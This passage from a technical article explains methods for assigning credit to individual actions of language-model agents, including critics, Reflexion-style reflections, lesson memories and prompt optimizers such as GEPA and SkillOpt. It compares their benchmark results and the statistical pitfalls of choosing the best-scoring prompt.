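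Li and colleagues' method, VICT, takes its comparisons from the program that grades the attempt. A grader for a flight-booking task might check the route, the budget and the booking separately before it returns one score. VICT keeps the individual checks, finds the recorded actions that satisfied or violated each one, and adjusts credit only for those actions. With VICT, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 91.0% on ALFWorld and 81.7% on WebShop.

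Li and colleagues say that a link between an action and a check makes the action eligible for credit but doesn't prove that the action caused the outcome. In the corridor, a grader that checks only whether the door is open would lead VICT to credit the door action. VICT could credit action 1 only if the grader also checked for the key.

### Why critics are hard to train on text

A critic with correct values would assign credit perfectly in the corridor, but language agents rarely provide the conditions for learning such values. The corridor has few states, and each recurs in at least about half of all attempts. But almost every language-agent transcript is unique after a few turns, so the critic has to estimate its value from similar transcripts, with only one score per attempt to learn from. Training also changes the agent's behaviour, which changes the correct values.

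A critic can be good at predicting which attempts will succeed and still be almost useless for choosing between two actions, because credit depends on small differences between much larger values. Suppose that true values across a task have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The critic then accounts for about 94% of the variation. But if a useful search raises the true value from 0.50 to 0.52, and the errors before and after the search are independent and normally distributed, the critic's estimate rises only 56% of the time. Errors in neighbouring states are probably similar and partly cancel, so the real figure may be higher.

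Liu and colleagues measured how often a PPO critic ranked pairs of candidate actions in the right order on ALFWorld and WebShop. They stopped attempts at various points, sampled several candidate actions at each one, and ran every candidate to the end several times to estimate its true value. The critic did worse the further the decision was from the end of the attempt, and in the furthest third it was close to guessing. A critic is most needed for these early decisions, because an early mistake is the hardest to trace from the final score. The critic's ranking improved over training as a whole, but unsteadily.

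Sutton told Mitchell that people learn fast because they represent a situation in a way that lets them see what to credit when new data arrives, and that deep learning still has no good method for finding such representations. A critic for text needs them to detect when two very different transcripts share the fact that matters.

One response is to give the critic fewer, larger steps. Zhang credits ArCHer, from early 2024, with pioneering hierarchical reinforcement learning for multi-turn agents. ArCHer trains its critic on complete turns by TD learning, then uses the critic's estimate for each turn to train the model's token generation within that turn. For an attempt with 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, the critic then evaluates 64 decisions. AgentPRM similarly uses a process reward model, which is trained to score intermediate steps. It scores each of an agent's actions by how promising it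 is for the final outcome, and a developer can use the scores in training or to choose between candidate actions while the agent runs.

### Predicting success and weighting the prediction

In SCALE, Liu and colleagues add a second output to the PPO critic and train it to predict the probability p_t that the task will eventually succeed. Each action's success error is p_{t+1} − p_t. For the final action, the actual outcome replaces p_{t+1}. SCALE combines these errors over later steps as GAE does. Like RUDDER, SCALE learns its predictions directly from final outcomes.

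SCALE then weights this credit by how reliable the critic's predictions currently are. For an agent that succeeds half the time, always predicting 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25. A critic with an error of 0.15 removes 40% of that. SCALE multiplies this 0.4 by the share of the variation in success that the critic explains. If that share is also 0.4, the success credit enters the update at 16% of its full strength. If the critic is no better than the constant guess, the weight is zero and the update uses only the ordinary PPO advantage.

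Liu and colleagues report these success rates, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. Every method learned from the same number of attempts, and each figure is the average of three runs.

| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 80.4 | 24.0 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 77.6 | 49.1 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 90.8 | 53.4 | 72.8 |
| SCALE | 97.4 | 66.5 | 83.8 |

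PPO, which uses an ordinary critic, slightly beat GRPO, which uses group comparison, on two benchmarks and did far worse on the third, so the choice between them seems to depend on the task. It may also depend on the model, since PPO fell behind GRPO on all three benchmarks with the 1.5-billion-parameter version. SCALE's lead over its closest rival was smaller than it appears in the table. BEACON, which guides training by milestones within the task, trailed SCALE by 2.9 points on ALFWorld, 2.2 on ScienceWorld and 4.1 on WebShop.

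Liu and colleagues also removed parts of SCALE one at a time, using the newer Qwen3-8B on two tool-use benchmarks. On BFCL-v4, which tests function calling, the full method averaged 51.75% and PPO 36.25%. The score fell to 39.75% when they used only one-step success errors, consistent with credit travelling back too slowly, and to 48.00% when they ignored reliability.

The most informative variant trains the critic to predict success but doesn't use the success credit. It scored 46.25%, so most of the improvement over PPO came without the new credit signal. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the same variant scored 43.97%, compared with 26.68% for PPO and 49.12% for full SCALE. Training the shared critic to predict success probably improves its ordinary value estimates. But a variant without success prediction scored 43.25% on BFCL-v4, seven points above PPO, even though the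 two methods should be very similar, so something else in the training set-up apparently contributed to the gain.

### Replacing the critic with a frozen model

*TRACE* avoids training a critic. While the agent practises search questions whose answers are known, a frozen copy of the original model reads the transcript after each tool call. The method measures how probable this copy finds the correct answer, as an average log-probability per token, ℓ_k after k tool calls. The distance still to go is d_k = −ℓ_k + ε, where ε is a small constant (0.1 in training). The value of the transcript and the credit for the next tool call are

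V_k = log(d₀ / d_k) and δ_k = V_{k+1} − V_k = log(d_k / d_{k+1})

The logarithm rewards relative progress. If −ℓ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the tool call earns log(0.3 / 0.2) = 0.41. An equal drop, from 5.1 to 5.0, earns only 0.02. The one-step credits add up to V at the end of the attempt, so an agent can't increase its total credit by adding useless searches.

One-step credit again covered too few steps. A search may return only a list of links, and the answer becomes probable when the agent opens one. *TRACE* therefore averages the progress over the current call and the next two, giving later progress less weight, and adds the result to the GRPO score. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions over a fixed collection of documents, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.0% without this progress credit and 35.6% with it. Looking too far ahead lowered the score to 28.9%, presumably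 because a call then received credit for unrelated later progress.

Averaged over four search benchmarks, *TRACE* scored 34.0 with the smaller model and 38.1 with the larger one, compared with 29.5 and 32.5 for GRPO. It also learned faster on BrowseComp-Plus, where the larger model was more accurate after 160 training steps with *TRACE* than after 200 steps of training on outcomes alone. All methods used the same data, tools and final reward, so this is fairly good evidence that assigning credit to individual turns helps, although each figure again comes from a single run.

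The probability that the frozen model assigns to the correct answer is only a proxy for the agent's chance of success. An agent that rules out a tempting wrong answer may have made progress without making the right one much more probable. The method also needs a short, known answer during training. When many different patches could complete a software repair, there is no single text whose probability would measure progress.

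## Credit from reading one failed attempt and writing a lesson

Averaging methods learn from an attempt's score or a model's estimate of it. The transcript contains far more information, including every file the agent opened, every error message and the agent's stated reasons for each step. A language model can read the transcript after a single failure and write a reflection for the next attempt.

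Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, argued for something like this in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He described a model that tries a maths problem hundreds of times and is then trained to make every token of the winning attempts more likely, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw" and said a person would review which parts had gone well and which had not. The wrong turns mostly cancel out over many attempts, so his objection is really to the number of attempts. Karpathy also said he had not seen anyone show convincingly that such a review works for the largest models, though the companies that build them publish little.

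### What prior knowledge adds

Suppose the corridor's transcript mentions a key on a hook at the start and ends with "the door is locked". A language model has learned in training what keys are for, so it can write "take the key first" after reading about one failure. TD(0) took about 174 attempts to raise the value of having the key above 0.5.

In a variant of this example, a shelf of 16 objects replaces the key. One of them, a blue stone, opens the door if the agent is carrying it. The agent walks past the shelf and finds the door shut. The transcript would be identical if any of the other objects opened the door, so a reader has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the right one. If the shelf also holds a key that fits nothing, prior knowledge makes a correct guess less likely, because a sensible reader will suggest the key.

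A reader can still learn quickly by planning the next attempts. If the agent carries eight of the sixteen objects, the result shows which half contains the stone. Halving the remaining candidates each time identifies the stone in four attempts. This works only if the door always behaves the same way and there is a record of what the agent carried each time. The information comes from the four outcomes, and the reader could not have obtained it by thinking longer about the first transcript.

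### How Reflexion works

Reflexion, the method behind the desk-lamp example, became the standard form of this idea. It works in a loop:

1. The actor, a language model that can take actions, attempts the task.
2. The evaluator scores the trajectory. It may be a comparison with the correct answer, a fixed rule, a set of tests or another language model.
3. If the attempt failed, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection.
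4. The program adds this reflection to the agent's memory, which usually holds only the last one to three.
5. The task starts again from the beginning, with the memory in the actor's prompt. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

Reflexion never changes the model's weights. Ideally, the reflection names an action that led to the later mistakes and an alternative that would have avoided them. Reflexion therefore assigns credit by comparing an action with an alternative the model imagines, without returning to that point to try it. The next attempt has the reflection in its prompt from the first step, so its score depends on the whole reflection and on chance.

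Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion in 2023 on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, with GPT-3 as the actor. ALFWorld reports only whether a task is complete, so the evaluator was a simple rule that triggered a reflection if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. Reflexion solved 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 rounds. An agent that restarted under the same rule but wrote no reflections stopped improving after about six rounds and finished 22 percentage points lower. This is good evidence that the reflections helped, because both agents could retry.

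On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues compared reflection with only showing the agent its last trajectory. Reflection scored 8 percentage points higher. The test had 100 questions, so the gain is about eight questions, and some of it could be chance.

Reflexion failed on WebShop, the simulated shop. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts at 100 shopping requests because the agent was not improving or writing useful reflections. They attribute this to the shop's search engine, which requires precise and varied queries. The agent can't tell from a failed search which query would have worked. Reflection also made no difference to a weak model, starchat-beta, which solved 26% of a set of Python problems with or without it.

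### When the agent doesn't know whether it failed

Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of Reflexion to see what each contributed, using GPT-4 on 50 hard Rust programming problems. In the full method, GPT-4 wrote its own tests, ran them and reflected on any failures.

| Version | Tests | Reflections | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | no | no | 60% |
| Reflection only | no | yes | 52% |
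| Tests only | yes | no | 60% |
| Full Reflexion | yes | yes | 68% |

Without tests, the agent could not tell whether its program already worked, so it went through every round of revision and broke some correct programs. Each 8-point gap in the table represents only four problems, so the table is weak evidence by itself. But results on two sets of Python problems support the same conclusion. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and the score fell from 80% to 77%.

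Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, removed the outcome signal. A model answered a question, criticised its answer and answered again, without learning whether it had been right. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one revision and 89.0% after two. When the program checked each answer against the correct one and stopped revising once they matched, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Huang and colleagues point out that Reflexion's gains on HotPotQA also depended on knowing whether an answer was correct.

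Using the correct-answer label to decide when to stop retrying can raise accuracy even if the model's self-criticism is worthless. On CommonSenseQA, a test with five options per question, GPT-3.5 initially answered 75.8% of questions correctly and reached 89.7% with the label. Two rounds of blind guessing among the four remaining options, without repeats, would have reached 87.9%, so self-criticism is hardly needed to explain the gain.

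Whether revision without feedback helps depends on how often it repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. If a is the initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers repaired and h the share of correct answers spoiled, the change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a)r − ah

Tianzhu Zhang (2026) uses this equation in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* to analyse 29 open models. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its correct ones wrong. Because its accuracy started at only 17.4%, revision raised it by 25.5 points. At the same rates, a model that started at 95% would lose about 16 points, and one that started at about 65% would break even. The 17.4% starting accuracy is well below this model's usual GSM8K score, so some of the gain may have come from fixing badly formatted or unfinished answers.

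Across all the models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning.

The type of task matters for newer models too. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz et al., 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. In one task, the models had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, a problem that is hard to solve but whose answers are easy to check. Revising without feedback raised Haiku's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek's from 78.6% to 92.7%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. But on multiple-choice reasoning puzzles, Haiku corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong.

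The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is thus too sweeping for current models. A model can evaluate its own answer when checking it is much easier than finding it. A locked door or a failing test suite gives an agent an even clearer signal. Even then, as Tayal and colleagues note, a model can receive accurate tool output and still trace the error to the wrong cause.

### Would another attempt have done as well?

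An agent that takes the key half the time has a 97% chance of opening the door at least once in five attempts, even if it remembers nothing between them. A reflection can save it a few attempts but can barely raise that chance. An agent that takes the key one time in a hundred has only a 5% chance over five attempts, so a correct lesson helps it much more.

On HotPotQA, Shinn and colleagues also tested agents that simply tried again, and reported that none of them solved a question it had failed the first time. But when *VRL-Bench* (2026) revisited the experiment, an agent without memory rose from 36% on its first attempt to 50% after retries, recovering 14 questions. The benchmark also varied how often the agent saw its stored reflections. Reflection's early advantage did not always last over more attempts, and showing the reflections every time did not always give the highest success rate.

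Other comparisons also favour plain retries. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) tested planning, graph colouring and an arithmetic puzzle, using a program that always judged answers correctly. Repeating the question until the program accepted an answer improved results about as much as giving detailed feedback. Potamitis (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, found that simple retries often beat more elaborate methods with written feedback.

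A model that sees its failed work tends to copy it. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) measured this in small code models. Reflection made consecutive programs less alike than other feedback did, but with a 1.5-billion-parameter model it scored 6.1 points below fresh attempts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reflection matched fresh attempts but used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

These results weaken the case for using reflection for short questions and small programs, where a fresh attempt takes little compute and may well succeed. They are less relevant to long agent tasks. In ALFWorld, performance levelled off with retries alone, and a reflection could pass on facts about the room that the agent would otherwise have had to rediscover. Much larger models may also write better reflections than the small ones in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*.

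### Training the model that writes the reflection

Reflexion takes for granted that the self-reflection model is good at assigning credit. Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Retroformer*, trained it to become better. If one attempt scores G_i and the next scores G_{i+1}, the reflection written between them receives the reward

r = G_{i+1} − G_i

Yao and colleagues used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write reflections and left the actor, GPT-3 or GPT-4, unchanged. The reflection is the trained model's only action between two attempts, so the reward always belongs to the reflection. But to get a high reward, the model still has to identify what the actor should do differently.

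In the corridor, a useless reflection after a failure earns a reward of 1 half the time, because the agent may take the key anyway, while the reflection "Take the key" earns 1 every time. A single reward can't separate the two reflections, but their averages over many attempts are 0.5 and 1. Retroformer therefore returns to averaging to find out which kinds of reflection help. Yao and colleagues also reduced the role of luck by making the actor choose its most probable output at each step.

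With GPT-3 as the actor, they report these success rates in percent.

| Method | HotPotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 34 | 62.7 | 33 |
| Reflexion, four retries | 50 | 84.3 | 35 |
| Retroformer, four retries | 54 | 100 | 36 |

Retroformer improves greatly on Reflexion only on ALFWorld, where it reached 97.8% after one retry, compared with 76.9% for Reflexion. On HotPotQA, it answered only four more questions correctly than Reflexion. Results on WebShop hardly changed, so better reflections did not make up for the missing information about which searches would work.

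A reward based on the next attempt's score favours advice that works, even when the diagnosis is wrong, as one of Yao and colleagues' examples shows. The agent had to name the *Teen Titans* spin-off that an actress had worked on. It found the right one, *Teen Titans Go!*, but answered with both titles. The untrained model's reflection recommended much the same searches again. The trained model's reflection was more useful because it recommended looking specifically for the spin-off, but it also wrongly stated that the agent had failed to find the series. The agent's actual mistake was to include the extra title.

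### Keeping lessons for other tasks

Reflexion's lessons are used only to retry the same task. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) wanted lessons that would help an agent succeed at a new task on its first attempt. Their agent practised on training tasks, using Reflexion to retry its failures. GPT-4 then compared failed and successful attempts at the same task and looked for patterns in successes across different tasks.

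GPT-4 kept its lessons in a numbered list and could add, edit, upvote, or downvote them. Each lesson started with a count of two. An edit or upvote raised the count by one, a downvote lowered it by one, and ExpeL deleted any lesson whose count reached zero. On a new task, the agent received the whole list and a few successful trajectories from similar tasks. One lesson was to consider an object's nature and typical use. With this advice, the agent looked for a pan on the stove instead of searching the drawers and cabinets.

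ExpeL raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 28% to 39% on HotPotQA and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld. With only the written lessons, the rate was 36% on HotPotQA and 50% on ALFWorld. With only the example trajectories, it was 31% and 55%. Lessons helped more with answering questions on HotPotQA, while examples helped more on ALFWorld, where the agent needed an exact sequence of actions.

When Zhao and colleagues also showed GPT-4 the reflections that the agent had written after its failures, success on HotPotQA dropped from 39% to 29%, barely above the rate for the agent with no lessons. They suggest that some reflections contained invented claims that misled GPT-4. Although the method builds on Reflexion, this result suggests that the retries were useful mainly for producing successes to compare with failures.

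Comparing a successful attempt with a failed one can help even where prior knowledge doesn't. If the agent in the blue-stone corridor picks up each of the 16 objects half the time, the objects it carried in the success but not in the failure are the stone and, on average, about four wrong candidates. A single failed transcript in which the agent carried nothing leaves all 16 as candidates. But all the environments that Zhao and colleagues used were deterministic. If the door sometimes jammed, the agent could fail while carrying the stone, and the comparison would wrongly rule the stone out.

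*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) works without a separate practice phase and without being given correct answers. The agent receives a stream of tasks. After each one, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes several lessons, drawing strategies to reuse from successes and mistakes to avoid from failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. For a new task, the program searches for similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

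On roughly 680 web-browsing tasks from WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, that of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 7.2 points, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 4.6 points. On the shopping tasks, the success rate was 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% when lessons from failures were added. That difference is only about six tasks, but the overall improvement is convincing because it is large and consistent across models.

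ReasoningBank's judge labeled only 72.7% of attempts correctly on the shopping tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy and found that the agent's success rate was similar for accuracies between 70% and 90%, and highest when every label was correct. This seems to conflict with the evidence that reflection needs a reliable outcome signal, but the difference is probably due to how the label is used. In Reflexion, the label decides whether the agent keeps or changes its answer, so a wrong label can make it abandon a correct answer. The label in ReasoningBank affects only what kind of lesson the model writes, and advice about how to use a website's filters may be sound even if the attempt was misjudged.

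Ouyang and colleagues also had the agent make five attempts at each task and compare them before writing lessons, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate further, to 51.8%. But ReasoningBank and ExpeL both add new lessons to memory without first checking that they improve the agent's score. GEPA, which rewrites an agent's standing instructions, includes such a check.

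## Rewriting a standing strategy and testing each rewrite

A strategy text, such as a system prompt or skill file, affects every task the agent performs, so a bad rule in it can do much more harm than a bad Reflexion lesson, which affects only one task. For example, a rule to always look for a key first will make the agent waste turns wherever no door is locked. A developer can guard against this by running the old and new texts on the same tasks and keeping the new one only if it scores higher.

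### How GEPA works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built the best-known method of this kind, and reported that it beat GRPO on average with far fewer attempts. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) improves systems made of one or more modules, each with its own prompt. One module might write search queries and another might answer from the results. The developer supplies a short starting prompt for each module, a scoring program, and two sets of tasks, one for feedback and one for validation. GEPA never changes the model's weights. It repeats these steps:

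1. The program picks a candidate, meaning a complete set of prompts, from the pool of candidates it has kept so far.
2. It picks one module to edit, taking the modules in rotation.
3. It runs the candidate on a small batch of feedback tasks, often three to five. It records the trajectories, the scores and any text the scoring produced, such as compiler errors or failed checks.
4. A reflection model reads the module's prompt and this record, attributes successes and failures to parts of the prompt, and writes a new version.
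5. The program runs the new candidate on the same batch and discards it unless the average score rises.
6. If the score rises, the candidate joins the pool and the program scores it on the whole validation set.

When the budget of attempts runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

GEPA rewrites the modules' prompts in turn, without diagnosing which module caused the failures. If the query-writing prompt caused them but it is the answering module's turn, the reflection model can only edit the answering prompt. That rewrite probably won't raise the score, so GEPA will discard it and reach the query-writing prompt on a later turn. The score test can also reject a rewrite that targets the wrong part of a prompt. Because the test only compares the scores of the new and old prompts, it can accept a rewrite that helps for a reason the reflection model didn't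 identify.

On a batch of three tasks, however, the test is weak. If a rewrite has no effect and the agent passes each task half the time, independently on every run, the new prompt will still beat the old one 34% of the time. GEPA relies on the validation set to catch these cases.

The validation scores also determine which candidates GEPA edits next. GEPA keeps every prompt that is among the best on at least one validation task, then removes any that another prompt matches or beats on every task. Suppose there are four tasks, each with a locked door. The agent opens the first three doors with prompt A, only the fourth with prompt B, and only the first with prompt C. GEPA removes C because A also opens the first door, along with two others. It then picks A three times in four and B one time in four, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is best. A search that always edits the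 prompt with the best average would keep editing A, and might never use the instructions in B that help the agent open the fourth door.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on four benchmarks. The starting prompts scored 48.8% on average. Always editing the best candidate raised the average to 54.9%, while GEPA's rule raised it to 61.3%.

### A prompt before and after

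In one case, GEPA rewrote a prompt in a system that answers HotpotQA questions by searching Wikipedia twice. After the first search, a module reads a summary of the results and writes the second query. The module's starting prompt was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

The rewritten prompt is about a page long. It explains that the first search often covers only one of the subjects in the question, and that the second query should target what is missing instead of paraphrasing the question. In its example, the summary contains the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the second query should be for the region's population, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

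With GEPA's prompts, Agrawal and colleagues raised GPT-4.1 Mini's HotpotQA score from 38% to 69%. The starting prompt left a lot of room for improvement because it didn't explain what the second query was for. The rule about missing information should help with many questions, but the Madeira example probably comes from a single training question.

### Half a prompt that did nothing

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) applied GEPA to a longer task. One agent planned a research report and delegated the searching to another, which returned findings with citations. A wrong answer scored zero, and a correct one scored between 0 and 1 depending on whether the links worked, the sources were relevant and the sources supported the claims. GEPA rewrote both agents' prompts using 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks.

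On 500 test tasks about other topics, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. Two more runs with different random seeds gained 0.130 and 0.112, so the improvement is convincing. The useful rules were easy to understand: put the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, and check that the cited page supports the claim.

But nearly half of the winning text consisted of answers to training questions, and these seem to have been useless. The score rose by only 0.090 on the questions whose answers GEPA had copied into the prompts, about as much as on new topics. GEPA kept the copied answers because they were added in the same rewrites as the useful rules. Its test credits a whole rewrite, much as GRPO credits every action in a successful attempt.

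Lumer and colleagues also varied the feedback. The reflection model normally received a separate result for each citation check, with the judges' reasons. When it received only one combined number, the gain on new topics fell from 0.075 to −0.021. Each figure is an average of only two runs, but the difference makes sense because a report that a source doesn't support its claim already narrows down the cause of a low score. The scoring program had therefore done part of the credit assignment before the reflection model started.

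### When the score arrives two weeks later

Testing a rewrite takes much longer when its effects are delayed. If a shop has to wait two weeks to see the full effect of a price change on sales, each pass through GEPA's loop would take at least that long. *RASO* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues) avoids the wait by predicting the result. It trains a model on an e-commerce platform's past records to estimate the action value Q(s, a), which here is a product's total sales over the next 7 or 14 days, given its current state (s) and a proposed discount and advertising budget (a).

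RASO (Role-Aware Shared Reflection for Multi-Agent Orchestration) revises each decision before it takes effect rather than rewriting a standing strategy. One agent diagnoses the product's situation, another gathers specialist information, and a third writes explicit if-then rules and chooses an action. A reflection model then criticises their work, and the agents revise it. To assign blame, a language model scores the diagnosis, the plan's logic and how well the action matches the rules. Niu and colleagues treat the role with the lowest score as the point of failure. They trained the reflection model to prefer criticisms that improved both the predicted sales and these scores.

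The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.935 with actual sales, but popular products tend to stay popular, so the model could predict sales well without correctly ranking two actions. A critic for a language agent could have the same problem. The model also predicts sales, not profit, and a large discount can raise sales while reducing profit.

Niu and colleagues report that, in a one-week live test, agents with reflection achieved 1.34% more sales by value and a 5.81% higher return on investment than agents without it. They give no margins of error, and one week is too short to observe a 14-day effect. The result suggests that the reflections helped, but it can't show that the agents blamed the right role.

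### Limiting each edit

Rewriting a whole prompt can delete rules that were working. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by limiting how much changes at once. It improves a skill file, a document of procedures that the agent reads before every task.

At each step the agent attempts a batch of tasks, usually 40. An optimizer model reads the failures and successes in groups of eight, because a fix based on a single trajectory tends to address only one odd case. It proposes passages to add, delete or replace, ranks these edits and applies at most four of them, a limit that falls to two as training goes on. The program then scores the new file on a separate set of selection tasks and keeps it only if it scores strictly higher than the current file.

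Rejected edits go into a record with the drop in score they caused, so the optimizer can avoid proposing them again. After each pass through the training tasks, the agent attempts the same 20 tasks with both the old file and the new one. The optimizer looks at which tasks improved and which got worse, then writes longer-term guidance that ordinary edits can't overwrite.

With GPT-5.5, SkillOpt raised the success rate on ALFWorld's household tasks from 83.6% to 95.5%. But a skill file that GPT-5.5 wrote from a description of the task, without seeing any attempts, reached 93.3%, just three fewer of the 134 tasks. Experience mattered much more for spreadsheet tasks, where the score was 41.8% with no skill file, 43.2% with one written in advance and 80.7% with SkillOpt.

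Yang and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks with parts of it removed. Removing the edit limit lowered the scores by 1.8 to 4.0 points, and removing the record of rejected edits lowered them by 1.6 to 4.6. Removing both the longer-term guidance and the optimizer's notes on which edits had worked lowered the spreadsheet score from 77.5% to 55.0% but barely changed the other two.

The smaller differences may be noise. Apparently the same default setting scored 61.3% on a set of maths problems in one comparison and 56.5% in another. The main results for all three benchmarks, including 66.9% on the maths problems, also match the best scores from trials of different settings, not the default scores. If Yang and colleagues used test scores to choose the settings, these results are somewhat too high.

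### Which parts of the loop help

Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, tested the parts of such a loop more systematically. They started from ACE, a method that keeps a playbook of separate rules. In ACE, one model diagnoses a failed attempt and another edits the rules, without first testing whether the edit helps. The researchers added six components one at a time, then combined all six and removed each in turn. They used two small models on four test sets covering everyday apps, web research and ranking answers, which gave eight comparisons for each component.

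One component, meant to improve credit assignment, has the agent attempt each task a second time with added playbook instructions to cite the rules it uses and point out missing guidance. The reflection model reads both trajectories but is given only the score of the ordinary attempt, because the extra instructions change how the agent behaves. Adding only this component to ACE helped in three of eight comparisons. Removing it from the full combination lowered the score in five, once by 10 points.

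Another component repeats each task several times, so that the reflection model can compare a success with a failure under the same playbook. Removing it lowered the score in seven of eight comparisons and made no difference in the other. These repeated attempts may explain why the citations were more useful in combination, since knowing which rules the agent followed helps when there is also a successful attempt to compare.

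Individual results varied a lot. When Vassilyev and colleagues stopped the full version from revisiting earlier failures, GPT-5.4 Nano's score on web research fell from 51.3% to 33.3%. This was below the starting playbook's 40.7%, so some of the drop is probably variation between runs.

They also tracked 57 app tasks during training and found that later playbooks failed some tasks that earlier ones had solved. Every version of the method solved each task at some point, but the best single playbook solved only 93% of them. Even in the full version, an average of about 13% of the tasks were ones that a recent playbook had solved and the current one failed.

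In the same experiments, GEPA scored below the starting prompt in three of four comparisons on app tasks, once by 9.1 points, even though it keeps its old candidates, which should protect it from forgetting. The starting prompt is one of these candidates, so the prompts GEPA chose must have scored at least as well on the 56 validation tasks, yet three of them did worse in the comparisons.

### How large a gain luck can produce

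A prompt's validation score is partly luck, and choosing the highest of several scores favours the lucky prompts. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate the size of this effect. Take the difference between a candidate's score and the starting prompt's score on each task, and let σ be the standard deviation of these differences. Over n tasks, the average difference has a standard error of σ/√n. If an optimizer tries k candidates and none is really better than the starting prompt, the best of them will still appear to gain about

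(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

In one GEPA run on HotpotQA, σ was 0.181, n was 100 and k was 9. The standard error is 0.0181 and √(2 ln 9) is 2.10, so the expected false gain is 0.038, or 3.8 points. The winning prompt gained only 1.3 points on the validation tasks. On 500 new tasks, it scored 0.8 points below the starting prompt, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that the formula overstates the expected false gain when there are few candidates. For nine independent, normally distributed errors, the exact factor is about 1.49, which reduces the expected false gain to 2.7 points. A simulation by Giummarra and colleagues gave a median of 2.6. Either figure is twice the gain that GEPA found. Rewrites of the same prompt also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so nine rewrites probably offer fewer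 than nine independent chances of a lucky score.

Halving the false gain takes four times as many validation tasks. The false gain grows slowly with the number of candidates. By the formula, going from 9 candidates to 90 raises it by a little over 40%.

### GEPA and SkillOpt on two more models

The HotpotQA run was part of a larger replication from October 2026. Giummarra and colleagues tested GEPA and SkillOpt with two open models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rewrites. Both methods started from minimal instructions. The test sets were 500 HotpotQA questions, with the relevant articles supplied, and 250 competition problems from MATH-500. The table gives scores in percent, based on word overlap with the correct answer for HotpotQA and exact match for MATH-500.

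| Prompt | HotpotQA, DeepSeek | HotpotQA, Qwen | MATH-500, DeepSeek | MATH-500, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 81.5 | 82.2 | 85.2 | 82.8 |
| GEPA | 80.9 | 82.2 | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| SkillOpt | 75.3 | 78.9 | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| Written by hand | 79.4 | 79.7 | 87.2 | 86.8 |

GEPA's gains on MATH-500 remained statistically significant for both models after a correction for multiple comparisons, as did SkillOpt's losses on HotpotQA. For Qwen on HotpotQA, GEPA found nothing better than the one-line prompt and returned it unchanged.

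Giummarra and colleagues also compared each validation gain for DeepSeek with the gain that luck alone could produce. The last three columns are in points.

| DeepSeek run | Candidates tried | Validation tasks | Expected from luck | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 100 | 3.8 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 100 | 7.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 100 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
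| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 50 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

The GEPA rows use a combined score that also rewards correct formatting and completed answers, so GEPA's MATH-500 gain is smaller here than its 5.6-point gain in exact matches. Only one validation gain was larger than the formula's estimate, and it was also the only one that clearly carried over to the test, but four runs are too few to make this a reliable rule.

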